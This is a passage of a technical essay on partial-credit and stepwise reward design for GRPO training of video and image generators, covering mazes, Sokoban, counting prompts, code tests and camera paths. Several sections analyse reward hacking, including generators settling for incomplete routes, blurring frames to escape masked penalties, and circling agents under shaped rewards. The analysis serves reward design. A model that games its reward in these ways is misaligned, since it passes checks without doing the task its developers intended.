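Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that exact match alone gave "limited improvement over SFT", which their own table contradicts. They reason that few videos match the reference route exactly, so most receive a reward of zero and early training gets a negligible signal. About two thirds of the videos would score zero at the start. But GRPO needs a group to include both matching and non-matching videos, and at this success rate up to 96% of groups do.

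The same discussion makes two further claims without giving numbers. It says that a reward for reaching the goal by any route produced long detours, and that precision alone did substantially better than the binary rewards. Both claims are believable, since a reward for arrival doesn't favor short routes and precision includes most of the information in exact match. But the table has no row for either run, and the appendix repeats the discussion without these two claims.

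Regular mazes were a poor test of partial credit because the generator already solved them often enough for exact match to provide a training signal. Sokoban would have been a better test. Its exact-match rate started at 4.2%, so at most 29% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. Training with the full reward raised the rate to 30.6%, but Liu and colleagues did not publish a Sokoban run trained on exact match alone.

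Their experiment with training on easy puzzles provides some indirect evidence instead. After SFT on easy regular mazes, the generator matched none of the 24 reference routes in the easy test set, though it completed 40.1% of the route on average before its first error. After reinforcement learning on easy mazes, it matched 87.5% of the routes. On easy Sokoban puzzles, the exact-match rate rose from 4.2% to 75.0%.

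If exact matches were really that rare in training, the early progress must have come mostly from partial credit. But a generator with a true success rate of 12% would still miss all 24 routes about one time in twenty, and with an exact-match reward, up to 64% of its groups would be mixed. A second run without the precision reward would show which explanation is correct.

### Starting without fine-tuning

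Partial credit did not remove the need for SFT in *Wan-R1*. Without SFT, exact match on regular mazes stayed at 0.0% even with the combined reward. Reinforcement learning also lowered the share of mazes in which the ball reached the goal from 6.9% to 2.8%, and average precision from 6.6% to 4.0%. Step deviation improved from 388.7 to 41.1, but it is measured only on videos in which the ball reaches the goal, about five before training and two after.

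Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse rewards. This makes sense for the route rewards. If a ball drifts off in a random direction, it fails within the first steps whatever else it does, so precision is almost the same for every rollout. The small precision that remains may mostly come from the ball starting in the right place.

But the combined reward has a third part, with a weight of 0.2, which measures the share of pixels in the maze's background that stay unchanged. Two different videos will hardly ever have exactly the same share, so the combined reward is dense even for the untuned generator. In a group where no ball makes progress, GRPO would scale up small differences in the background into advantages of the usual size, and training would then favour stable mazes, whatever the ball did.

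Liu and colleagues do not report the background score for this run, so we can't be certain that this happened. If it did, the run had a training signal, but the signal was about the wrong thing. Counting any difference in reward towards density would have hidden this problem, while measuring density separately for the route rewards would have revealed it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning can raise a generator's success rate enough for a binary reward to work. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the untuned generator solved none of the test puzzles, but after SFT it solved enough mazes to learn from a binary reward.

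More SFT would not have done the same for FlowFree, where doubling the number of passes barely changed the success rate. Successes were still rare when SFT stopped helping, and partial credit produced the further improvement. SFT first gets the generator to produce something that resembles a solution, and partial credit can then rank the attempts that fall short.

### Easier puzzles first

A curriculum that starts with easy puzzles and moves to harder ones can also raise the success rate. It changes the prompts, not the reward, so that groups contain both successes and failures from the start. As the generator improves, puzzles it once always failed become informative. Liu and colleagues suggest a curriculum as future work for generators without SFT.

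The experiment on easy puzzles resembles the first stage of a curriculum. Reinforcement learning on easy regular mazes raised exact match from 4.2% to 66.7% on medium mazes and from 0.0% to 29.2% on hard mazes. At that success rate on hard mazes, up to 94% of groups of eight samples would contain both successes and failures, so a second stage on hard mazes could probably use exact match alone.

For Sokoban, training on easy puzzles raised exact match from 0.0% to only 12.5% at the medium level and 4.2% at the hard level. A curriculum could continue with medium puzzles, where up to 66% of groups would contain both correct and incorrect samples, but going straight to hard puzzles would bring back the original problem. On irregular mazes, exact match fell at every level after the same training, so a curriculum is not a safe choice for every puzzle.

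The experiment shows that the skill can carry over to harder puzzles, which a curriculum needs. But the generator had also gone through SFT and received partial credit, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of easy puzzles or show that a curriculum can replace partial credit.

The easiest remedy depends on what the developer has. SFT needs example solutions, which a search program can supply for a maze but may be hard to obtain for a robot. A curriculum needs tasks of known difficulty and a skill that transfers between levels. Partial credit needs a verifier that can measure an incomplete solution, which takes more work than checking a finished one and adds new ways to score well without solving the task.

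### Counting and placing objects in images

Partial credit is also common in the training of image generators. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues compute the counting reward as follows:

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

N_gen is the number of objects the detector finds, and N_ref is the number in the prompt. Suppose a prompt specifies four giraffes, and the images in a group show one, two, three and three. A binary reward gives every image 0. The counting reward gives them 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75, so the update favours the images with three giraffes. The formula penalises a missing giraffe and an extra one equally.

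Miscounting by one object lowers the reward by 0.5 when the prompt asks for two objects and by 0.25 when it asks for four. GRPO compares each image only with others for the same prompt and then rescales the differences, so the larger penalty does not make prompts with small numbers more important.

For position and colour, an image gets part of the reward if it contains the right number of objects, and the rest if their position or colour is also correct. If the prompt asks for a bench to the left of a bear, an image without a bear gets nothing, an image with the bear on the wrong side gets the first part, and a correct image gets the full reward. A binary reward would give the first two images the same score.

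The table shows GenEval accuracy before and after training with these rewards. The last column comes from Wang and Yu, who repeated the training with *Flow-GRPO* and the same rules for partial credit. Both training runs include a KL penalty.

| Task | Before | After, *Flow-GRPO* | After, Wang and Yu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
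| Colours of two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| All six tasks | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The gains are large, and a second group also obtained them. Neither video paper has both of these strengths. Some of the counting skill also extended beyond the training prompts. In *Flow-GRPO*, training a generator on requests for two to four objects raised its accuracy on requests for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48.

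Neither paper trains a generator with a binary version of the same reward, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from partial credit. The formula for mixed groups suggests that partial credit may not have been necessary. With an accuracy of 0.24 on position and 24 images per group, a binary reward would produce a mixed group up to 99.9% of the time. For counting, where accuracy started at 0.50, the figure is even higher.

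Liu and colleagues also chose their mix of prompts according to the generator's initial accuracy. For every seven prompts about position, they used five about counting, three about the colours of two objects, one about a single object's colour and one about pairs of objects. They left out prompts for a single object, which the generator already got right 98% of the time. Up to 38% of groups for such prompts would still have contained both right and wrong images, but most of the computation would have gone into groups whose images all earned the same reward, and there was little left to improve.

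## What partial credit costs

Partial credit lets GRPO rank the videos in a group where every video fails, but it does so by rewarding failures. If the reward for an incomplete solution is high enough, a generator that never finishes a maze can earn more than one that often does.

### When never finishing earns more

In *Wan-R1*, Liu and colleagues weight exact match at 0.3, precision at 0.5 and an unchanged maze layout at 0.2. Consider two hypothetical generators that both keep the layout intact. One always gets the first 90% of the route right but never completes it, so it earns 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.65. The other solves the maze with probability q and otherwise goes wrong at the first step, so it earns either 1.0 or 0.2, for an average of 0.2 + 0.8q.

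The two averages are equal at q = 0.5625, so a bold generator that solves half of its mazes earns a lower average reward than a cautious one that solves none.

To see what sets this threshold, let a be the weight of exact match, b the weight of precision, and f the share of the route that the cautious generator completes. The layout score adds the same amount to both averages and drops out. The cautious generator then earns b·f and the bold one earns (a + b)·q, so the cautious one earns more when

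q < b·f / (a + b)

A larger bonus for complete solutions raises a and lowers the threshold. Partial credit for the bold generator's failed attempts also lowers the threshold, from 0.56 to 0.36 if those attempts complete half the route on average.

GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so it does not compare average rewards directly. The last column of the table gives the value of q at which cautious and bold videos have the same average advantage, assuming groups of eight with four of each kind. The weight of precision stays at 0.5.

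| Weight of exact match | Threshold for average reward | Threshold for average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 (*Wan-R1*) | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 |

The rescaling makes little difference at the weights used in *Wan-R1*, but it matters a lot with a very large bonus, because the bonus has no effect in a group where no video succeeds. Each cautious video in such a group gets an advantage of +1 and each bold one gets −1, regardless of the size of the bonus.

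The example leaves out learning. Successful bold videos get the highest advantages, so if the generator can learn how they differ from the failures, q will rise and may cross the threshold. The two strategies also rarely conflict in a maze, since a ball that has made nine correct moves out of ten needs only one more. A conflict is more plausible in FlowFree, where joining some pairs by short paths can cut off cells that the other paths need.

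*Wan-R1* shows no sign that generators settled for incomplete routes. On Sokoban, exact match rose from 4.2% to 30.6%, while average precision rose only from 44.3% to 46.9%. If every exact match has a precision of 100%, the average precision of the failures fell from about 42% to 23%. Part of that fall must come from nearly complete routes becoming complete, but settling for incomplete routes would have raised the average.

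On irregular mazes, exact match and precision both fell while the layout score stayed at 98.1%, so the average reward on the test mazes dropped from about 0.72 to 0.68. If the generator had given up complete routes for partial credit, its reward should have risen, so something else caused the fall in exact match.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping, and it can teach the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned rewards whenever it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing when it turned away.

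Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a small example. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move towards the goal also gives a bonus of 3, a move forwards and a move back total +2 − 1 = +1, and an agent that repeats them enough times collects more than the goal's reward. Subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal fixes this. A move forwards and back then totals +2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

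Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add the reward

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The theorem states that the best behaviour with the added reward is also the best behaviour without it, and the reverse.

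The proof is short if one adds up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel. If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so this term changes the total reward of every behaviour by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, an added reward of any other form can make a worse behaviour optimal.

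A good potential estimates how much reward the agent can still earn from a state. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent crossing a grid loses 1 unit of reward per step, and each move succeeds 80% of the time. A suitable potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Such shaping doesn't change the agent's goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting with better estimates of what each action is worth.

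Partial credit may not speed up learning much in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based shaping hardly helped a humanoid robot learn faster, though the results depended less on the scale of the added rewards than with ordinary reward shaping.

### Why the theorem does not protect a finished video

The theorem doesn't cover the precision reward because training gives it once, at the end, and the amount depends on the ending. A video that completes 90% of the route keeps 0.45 of extra reward, while one that fails immediately keeps none. The proof requires the final potential to be the same for every ending, a condition the cautious generator violates.

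Changing the reward to meet this condition would not help standard Flow-GRPO, which gives every denoising step the same advantage. If the partial credit cancelled as the theorem requires, it would add the same amount to the reward of every rollout that started from the same noise. GRPO would then remove that amount when it subtracted the group's mean, so the partial credit would have no effect on training. Potential-based credit can affect GRPO only if different steps get different advantages.

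Those steps would also have to be denoising steps, because denoising steps are the generator's actions. A half-denoised video already contains a blurred version of the whole clip, so no denoising step corresponds to the ball entering a particular cell.

Precision avoids the bicycle's problem because it counts each step of the reference route at most once and can't exceed 1, so a ball that rolls back and forth gains nothing. Partial credit without such a limit is riskier. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that earns a reward for getting the ball as well as for scoring, and may end up touching the ball repeatedly instead of scoring.

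### Small differences become large advantages

Another problem comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Two invented groups of four videos, scored with the weights in *Wan-R1*, illustrate this. In the first group, the balls complete 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the route, and every video has a layout score of 0.95. In the second, all four balls make the same wrong turn halfway, and the layout scores are 0.940, 0.942, 0.944 and 0.946.

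| Video | Reward, first group | Reward, second group | Advantage in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.4380 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.4384 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.4388 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.4392 | +1.34 |

The rewards in the first group are 250 times as far apart as those in the second, but both groups influence the generator equally. A difference of 0.002 in the layout score could come from video compression or a flicker in the background. If the reward had used only exact match, the second group would have had no effect.

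The share of noise in an update depends on how large the measurement errors are relative to the real differences in reward. If the real rewards in a group have standard deviation σ and the measurement errors have standard deviation e, the errors account for about e² / (σ² + e²) of the squared advantages. With e = 0.01, that share is 1% when σ is 0.1 and 50% when σ is 0.01.

This problem can get worse as the generator improves. After training, the generator matched the reference route in 94.4% of 3D mazes. At that success rate, all eight videos in a group would be correct at least 63% of the time, and only the layout score would separate them. The layout score on these mazes was 95.7% before reinforcement learning and 95.6% after, so any updates that favoured a higher layout score did not measurably raise it.

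Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this effect an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. It arises because reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images made for the same prompt. When the researchers trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS, its images became oversaturated, and when they trained it on UnifiedReward, its images became unnaturally dark.

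The paper derives that the size of the update is proportional to one over the standard deviation. That would require the differences in reward to stay fixed while the standard deviation shrinks, which can't happen because the standard deviation measures those differences. The problem is that a group with nearly equal rewards gets an update of the usual size when it should get a much smaller one.

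### Comparing images in pairs

The remedy in *Pref-GRPO* is to replace scores with comparisons. A reward model looks at every pair of images in a group and picks the better one, and each image's reward is its win rate:

wᵢ = (number of other images that image i beats) / (G − 1)

GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages in the usual way. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev with groups of eight. UniGenBench measures how well images match their prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer.

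| Training reward | UniGenBench, overall | Logical reasoning | Text | UnifiedReward | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 30.91 | 32.18 | 3.04 | 1.27 |
| HPS | 58.77 | 28.18 | 31.32 | 3.09 | 1.34 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 32.05 | 34.44 | 3.14 | 1.38 |
| Win rate | 69.46 | 44.09 | 47.13 | 3.26 | 1.44 |

The gains are substantial, but win rates do not stop the amplification. If the reward model ranks eight images consistently, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the advantages range from −1.53 to +1.53. Eight nearly identical images therefore get the same spread of advantages as eight very different ones. Even if the model picks winners at random, dividing by the group's standard deviation still produces advantages of the usual size.

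Win rates have two other benefits that may explain the result. They limit how much one extreme score can affect the update, since the largest possible advantage in a group of eight falls from 2.65 to 1.53 when the ranking is consistent. People and models may also judge close pairs more reliably than they score each image alone.

The two runs also use different reward models, with win rates from UnifiedReward-Think in one and scores from UnifiedReward in the other. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better reward model. The generator trained on win rates scored higher on UnifiedReward than the one trained to maximise that score. If the score-trained generator had mainly been exploiting UnifiedReward, it should have scored highest. Training on ranks derived from UnifiedReward's scores would separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the reward model.

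### Changing the division

For a maze, a verifier can measure how far the ball got, so changing the division by the standard deviation is simpler than comparing videos in pairs. One option is to add a constant to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.05, the largest advantage in the first of the two maze groups falls from 1.34 to 0.93, while in the second it falls to 0.01. The constant should be larger than the verifier's typical error and smaller than the score differences that matter.

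Another option is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. *VeRPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this when training language models to write code, because the division inflates advantages in groups with little variance. But the division also strengthens the signal from rare successes. With a binary reward and groups of 16, it gives a group with one success the same total influence, measured by the squared advantages, as a group with eight. Without the division, the group with one success has about a quarter as much influence as the other. Leaving it out would therefore reduce noise on an easy maze but weaken learning on FlowFree.

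For image generators, the VGPO method adds a term for the absolute size of the rewards to the group normalisation. According to Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO methods, this is meant to keep the training signal from vanishing when the rewards in a group are similar. Reducing noise instead calls for a weaker signal from such groups.

### Passing some of the tests or all of them

Code generation is much like puzzle solving. The obvious way to give partial credit is to reward a program for the share of tests it passes. But if many tests are easy, a program that handles only empty lists and single numbers can pass most of them without solving the problem.

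In April 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder-14B, a language model for programming trained with an all-or-nothing reward. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* reports that the team avoided partial rewards because they could lead to reward hacking. *Open, Compact Code Generator* says the model earned a reward only if its program passed all of a problem's 15 hardest tests, judged by input length, within 6 to 12 seconds.

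DeepCoder solved 60.6% of the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from. This shows that an all-or-nothing reward can work, but not that credit per test would have done worse. According to Agentica's model card, *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the team also filtered the training problems by difficulty in advance, which suits this reward because it helps to avoid groups where every program passes or every program fails.

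All-or-nothing rewards need accurate tests. Luo and colleagues found that flawed or missing tests in several datasets produced misleading rewards, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. If each of 15 tests independently had a 2% chance of wrongly failing a correct program, only 74% of correct programs would earn the reward. With credit per test, a correct program would lose 2% of its reward on average. Exact-match scoring in a maze has the same weakness, because one misread position reduces the reward to 0.

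*VeRPO* brings back credit per test but gives harder tests more weight. A test that a share ρ of the programs in a group pass gets weight e^(−αρ), where α sets how strongly difficulty counts. The method divides each weight by roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so a large set of easy tests can't outweigh a few hard ones.

A hypothetical problem has eight easy tests, which 90% of programs pass, and two hard ones, which 10% pass. In the table, α is 2.

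| Program passes | Share of tests | Weighted by difficulty | Also adjusted for similar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight easy tests | 0.80 | 1.32 | 0.17 |
| Four easy tests and both hard ones | 0.60 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| All ten | 1.00 | 2.96 | 0.98 |

The weights reverse the order of the first two programs. They also give the second program nearly the same score as a correct one, although it fails four tests. *VeRPO* therefore calculates a separate advantage based on whether the program passes every test, and adds the two advantages together.

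Wang and colleagues report that, across several benchmarks, *VeRPO* increases the share of problems solved at the first attempt by up to 8.83% over baselines that include GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. Some of that gain may not come from partial credit, because *VeRPO* also omits standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The result is still good evidence that partial credit can help on code when combined with a reward for full success, so DeepCoder's caution need not apply to every design.

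The same idea could improve the maze reward. A step along a corridor without branches is like an easy test, because the ball has only one way forward. *Wan-R1* gives that step the same credit as the right choice at a junction. Giving less weight to steps that the group usually gets right would shift credit towards the choices at junctions.

### Bonuses, thresholds and schedules

Of these compromises, *Wan-R1* uses only a completion bonus. Liu and colleagues published results for only one bonus size and none for precision alone, so their experiments don't show how much the bonus helped or whether a larger one would work better.

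A threshold withholds some of the credit until an output meets a condition. In *Flow-GRPO*, for example, an output earns the position and colour rewards only if it has the right number of objects. The experiments did not compare these rewards with partial credit that lacks this condition.

For a maze, the problem a threshold solves depends on where it is set. Giving no credit below half the route would remove small differences between poor videos, but the cautious generator would still earn its full 0.65. Limiting the credit for any incomplete route to half the precision reward would reduce that to 0.45. The bold generator would then earn more than the cautious one once it solved 31% of its mazes, instead of 56%. But a video that gets halfway would earn the same as one that nearly finishes.

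A schedule starts with partial credit and moves to exact match as the generator improves:

R = (1 − λ)·precision + λ·exact match, with λ rising from 0 to 1

For average rewards, the cautious generator's threshold becomes 0.9·(1 − λ), which falls from 0.9 to 0 as λ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Raising λ too early would bring back groups in which every reward is 0. With eight videos per group and puzzles of equal difficulty, a 25% success rate means about 90% of groups contain both successes and failures, so it could be safe to start raising λ around that point.

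The FlowFree results support the first stage of such a schedule, and the run on regular mazes with exact match alone supports the last. Neither video team tested the change from one to the other, and Liu and colleagues leave changing the weights during training to future work.

A very large completion bonus would make a similar change separately for each group. Suppose one video out of eight solves the maze and the others complete 10% to 70% of the route. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 4.0 reduces the difference between the advantages of the best and worst failures from 1.37 to 0.21, so the update mostly separates success from failure. In a group without a success, the bonus has no effect and precision ranks the videos as before. A large bonus removes the need to choose when to switch, but on hard puzzles the reward would still favour cautious videos until the generator began to solve them.

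## Assigning credit within a video and within its generation

A completion bonus or a threshold changes the size of a video's reward, but the whole video still gets a single number. A reward can also give more feedback by scoring stretches of frames or denoising steps separately. With separate scores for stretches of frames, a camera move that goes wrong halfway can still earn credit for its first half, and with separate scores for denoising steps, a step that improved the video can earn more than one that spoiled it. Partial credit, by contrast, can rank two failed maze videos while giving every frame and denoising step within each video the same score.

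GRPO changes the probabilities of denoising steps, not of frames, so scoring some frames separately helps only if training can connect those scores to the denoising steps that produced the frames.

### Scoring a camera path in segments

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Camera-Controlled Video Generation with Verifiable Geometry Reward*, train a generator to film a scene along a given camera path. After SFT on 314,000 videos, they apply GRPO with a reward that compares each generated video with a reference video:

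1. A 3D estimator recovers the camera's position and direction in every frame of both videos, along with a measure of confidence.
2. The procedure rescales the generated path to fit the reference path, because a video alone does not reveal the true size of a scene.
3. It cuts both paths into short segments that do not overlap.
4. For each segment, it works out how the camera moved from start to end and compares the two motions. The translation error e_t is the distance between the two displacements, capped at 1. The rotation error e_R is the angle between the two turns.
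5. It scores segment k as follows and masks out segments where the estimator had low confidence in the generated frames.

s_k = −(λ_t·e_t(k) + λ_R·e_R(k))

The weights λ_t and λ_R balance the two errors. A perfect segment scores 0, and every other segment scores below 0. As in robot navigation, the verifier depends on a learned model to extract the camera's path.

Comparing motion within each segment keeps a mistake in one segment from lowering the scores of the others. Suppose the camera should move straight ahead for four one-metre segments, but turns 10 degrees at the end of the first and then goes straight. It points the wrong way in every later frame and ends about half a metre from where it should be, but only the first segment loses points. The precision reward for mazes, by contrast, gives no credit for anything after the first error.

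However, such a score can't detect whether errors add up. A camera that turns 5 degrees too far left in each of four segments ends up 20 degrees off course. If the errors alternate between left and right, it ends up facing the correct way, but the rotation errors in both videos are the same size. The reward therefore suits smooth camera work better than a robot's walk to a particular chair.

The table shows results on RealEstate10K, a public collection of videos with known camera paths. Visual quality is a learned preference score.

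| Task | Translation error, SFT | After RL | Rotation error, SFT | After RL | Visual quality, SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-video | 0.0395 | 0.0293 | 0.651 | 0.514 | 5.30 | 5.91 |
| Image-to-video | 0.0337 | 0.0286 | 0.561 | 0.469 | 5.02 | 4.87 |

Both errors fell by 15 to 26%, although visual quality dropped slightly in image-to-video generation. The evaluation uses the estimator π³, while the reward is described only as using "a large 3D model". If π³ also supplied the reward, some of the improvement could come from the generator learning to exploit π³'s mistakes. Repeating the evaluation with a different estimator would test this.

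### Segment scores with one probability ratio

Wang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to dense feedback at the level of segments. But their update can't direct that feedback to the segments it concerns. They pool the segment scores of all rollouts in a group, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives each segment its own advantage A_k. The probability ratio ρ, however, covers a whole denoising step of the whole video. While ρ stays within the clipping range, the average over K segments is

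(ρ·A₁ + ρ·A₂ + … + ρ·A_K) / K = ρ · (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_K) / K

The update therefore depends only on the video's average advantage. An invented group of two videos shows what this loses.

| Video | Score, first half | Score, second half | Advantage, first half | Advantage, second half | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

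The segment scores show which half of each video was better, but the averages are zero, so the generator learns nothing from this group.

Segment scores do have two smaller effects. Once ρ rises above the clipping range, segments with positive advantages stop pushing it up, but those with negative advantages still push it down, which restrains large changes. Dividing by the spread of all segment scores also keeps the update small when the videos' averages are nearly equal, whereas standard GRPO would magnify the small differences between them.

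Assigning real credit to segments would require a separate ratio for each one. This is possible in principle because the sampler adds independent noise to each part of the compressed video, so the probability of a denoising step is a product with one factor per segment. Training could then weight each segment's ratio by that segment's advantage. The credit would still be approximate, because noise added to one segment affects all the others at the next denoising step.

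Segment scores nevertheless did better than a score for the whole clip in a test on 100 image-to-video clips.

| Training | Translation error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.0280 | 0.444 |
| Reward for the whole clip | 0.0277 | 0.374 |
| Reward for segments | 0.0238 | 0.329 |

Wang and colleagues don't explain how they computed the score for the whole clip. If it compares only the start and end of the camera's path, segment scores are better because they also measure the path in between. Averaging the segment scores into one reward per video before computing advantages would show whether keeping them separate matters. The results are also sensitive to other settings. Adding random noise at five denoising steps instead of three raised the errors to 0.0278 and 0.444, which removed nearly all of the gain.

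### Hiding errors in unclear frames

Masking is meant to protect the generator from the estimator's mistakes, but it may also let the generator avoid a penalty. Suppose a video has three segments with scores of −0.1, −0.1 and −0.7, an average of −0.3. If the last segment becomes too blurred for the estimator, its score is masked. Leaving that score out raises the average to −0.1, and setting it to 0, the score for a perfect segment, raises the average to −0.07. Wang and colleagues don't specify which they do.

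Either way, a generator can gain by making frames hard to reconstruct when it would otherwise follow the path badly. If masked segments count as 0, it gains from doing this even when it would otherwise follow the path fairly well.

The results show no sign that this became common. Wang and colleagues found that the share of pixels for which π³ had more than minimal confidence rose from 91.7% to 92.3% in image-to-video and from 90.8% to 91.7% in text-to-video. Widespread blurring should have lowered it. But the average could have risen despite a few bad segments, and training lasted only 200 iterations. Plotting the share of masked segments during training would be a more direct check.

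Giving masked segments the lowest score in the group would remove the incentive, but it would also penalize a faithful video of a blank wall, which gives the estimator little information. It might be better to mask a segment only if the estimator also has low confidence on the reference video, since the difficulty then probably comes from the scene rather than the generator.

### Why every denoising step gets the same credit

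Standard Flow-GRPO assigns every denoising step the same advantage, computed from the finished output. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) explains that a reward model can reliably score only the finished output, because a half-denoised sample usually contains too little clear visual information.

In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) point out that giving every generation step the same credit for the final image can reinforce mistakes. If an early step gives an object the wrong colour and a later step corrects it, the image earns a high reward and the update makes both steps more likely.

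Over many rollouts, though, the wrong colour should lead to low rewards more often than the right one, so on average the updates still make it less likely. Shared credit therefore mainly makes learning noisier and slower, and the extra rollouts take a lot of compute when each one is a full video.

### Gains that add up to the final reward

One remedy is to score an unfinished image by finishing it. *DenseGRPO* (2026) takes the mixture after each denoising step, completes it with the deterministic sampler and scores the result. Let S_j be this score after j steps, so that S₀ belongs to the starting noise and S_n to the finished image. The gain of step j is

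g_j = S_j − S_{j−1}

The gains of all n steps add up to S_n − S₀ because the intermediate scores cancel, as in the shaping theorem. Savani and colleagues start every rollout in a group from the same noise, so S₀ is the same for all of them, and the image with the highest total gain also has the highest final reward. Maximising the total gain therefore leaves the goal of training unchanged.

The table follows two invented images, A and B, from the same starting noise through three denoising steps.

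| Denoising step | Score of A | Gain of A | Score of B | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | +0.4 | | +0.1 |

The total gains differ by 0.3, as do the final scores. Each step's credit depends on how the method turns gains into advantages. Savani and colleagues use the mean and standard deviation of all gains in the group. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, calculate both separately for each step. The next table shows the advantages of image A.

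| Denoising step | One final reward | Gains scaled together | Gains scaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1.03 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1.79 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +0.09 | +1 |

With one final reward, the update reinforces the first step of A even though it made the image worse. Both methods based on gains suppress that step. But separate scaling gives the third step as much weight as the second, although A gained only 0.1 more than B at the third step and 0.5 more at the second. It also means the advantages no longer add up to a total that ranks images by final reward. Savani and colleagues found that scaling the gains together led to faster learning, but both options reached a similar reward in the end.

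The cancellation applies to the total, but training credits each step only with its own gain. It therefore penalizes a step that lowers the score now, even if that step makes a larger rise possible later. This happens because S_j comes from a single deterministic continuation. The average final reward over all the ways the random sampler might continue would avoid the problem, because it would already include the later rise. In a maze, the deterministic continuation might reach the goal when half of the random ones would fail, so S_j would be 1 when the average is 0.5.

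Savani and colleagues also tried giving each step some credit for later gains, which brought no clear improvement. Looking only one step ahead therefore seems to work about as well for images.

### Extra credit for turning points

TP-GRPO, the method of Tong and colleagues, gives some steps credit for what follows. A turning point is a step at which the score begins to move in the same direction as it does over the whole rollout. Such a step receives the difference between the final score and the score just before it:

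a_j = S_n − S_{j−1}

Suppose the scores are 0.50, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. The score rises overall but falls at the first step, so the second step is a turning point. Its own gain is only 0.05, but it receives a credit of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The later steps are still credited with their own gains of 0.15 and 0.20, so the method counts those gains twice. The credits add up to 0.65, although the score rose by only 0.30, and the guarantee from the shaping theorem no longer applies.

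Whether a step counts as a turning point also depends on the random noise in later steps, so some of the extra credit is due to luck.

Tong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards. One version of TP-GRPO uses a_j at every turning point, and a stricter version uses it only where the step's own gain and the later change in score have the same sign.

| Reward | Before training | Flow-GRPO | TP-GRPO | TP-GRPO, stricter |
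|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.603 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Text accuracy | 0.455 | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.965 |
| PickScore | 21.44 | 24.02 | 24.73 | 24.67 |

Flow-GRPO was already close to the maximum on the two verifiable rewards, and the differences were at most 1.4 percentage points. The evidence is stronger for PickScore. Without a KL penalty, TP-GRPO needed about 700 training steps to reach the reward that Flow-GRPO reached after 2,300, and it stayed ahead when both trained for the same amount of time.

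The experiments don't include gains without the extra credit for turning points, so they don't show whether turning points help.

### The price of scoring every step

Savani and colleagues also report faster learning. When they trained on PickScore with standard guidance settings and tested on GenEval, their method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68. With guidance switched off, both scored 0.60.

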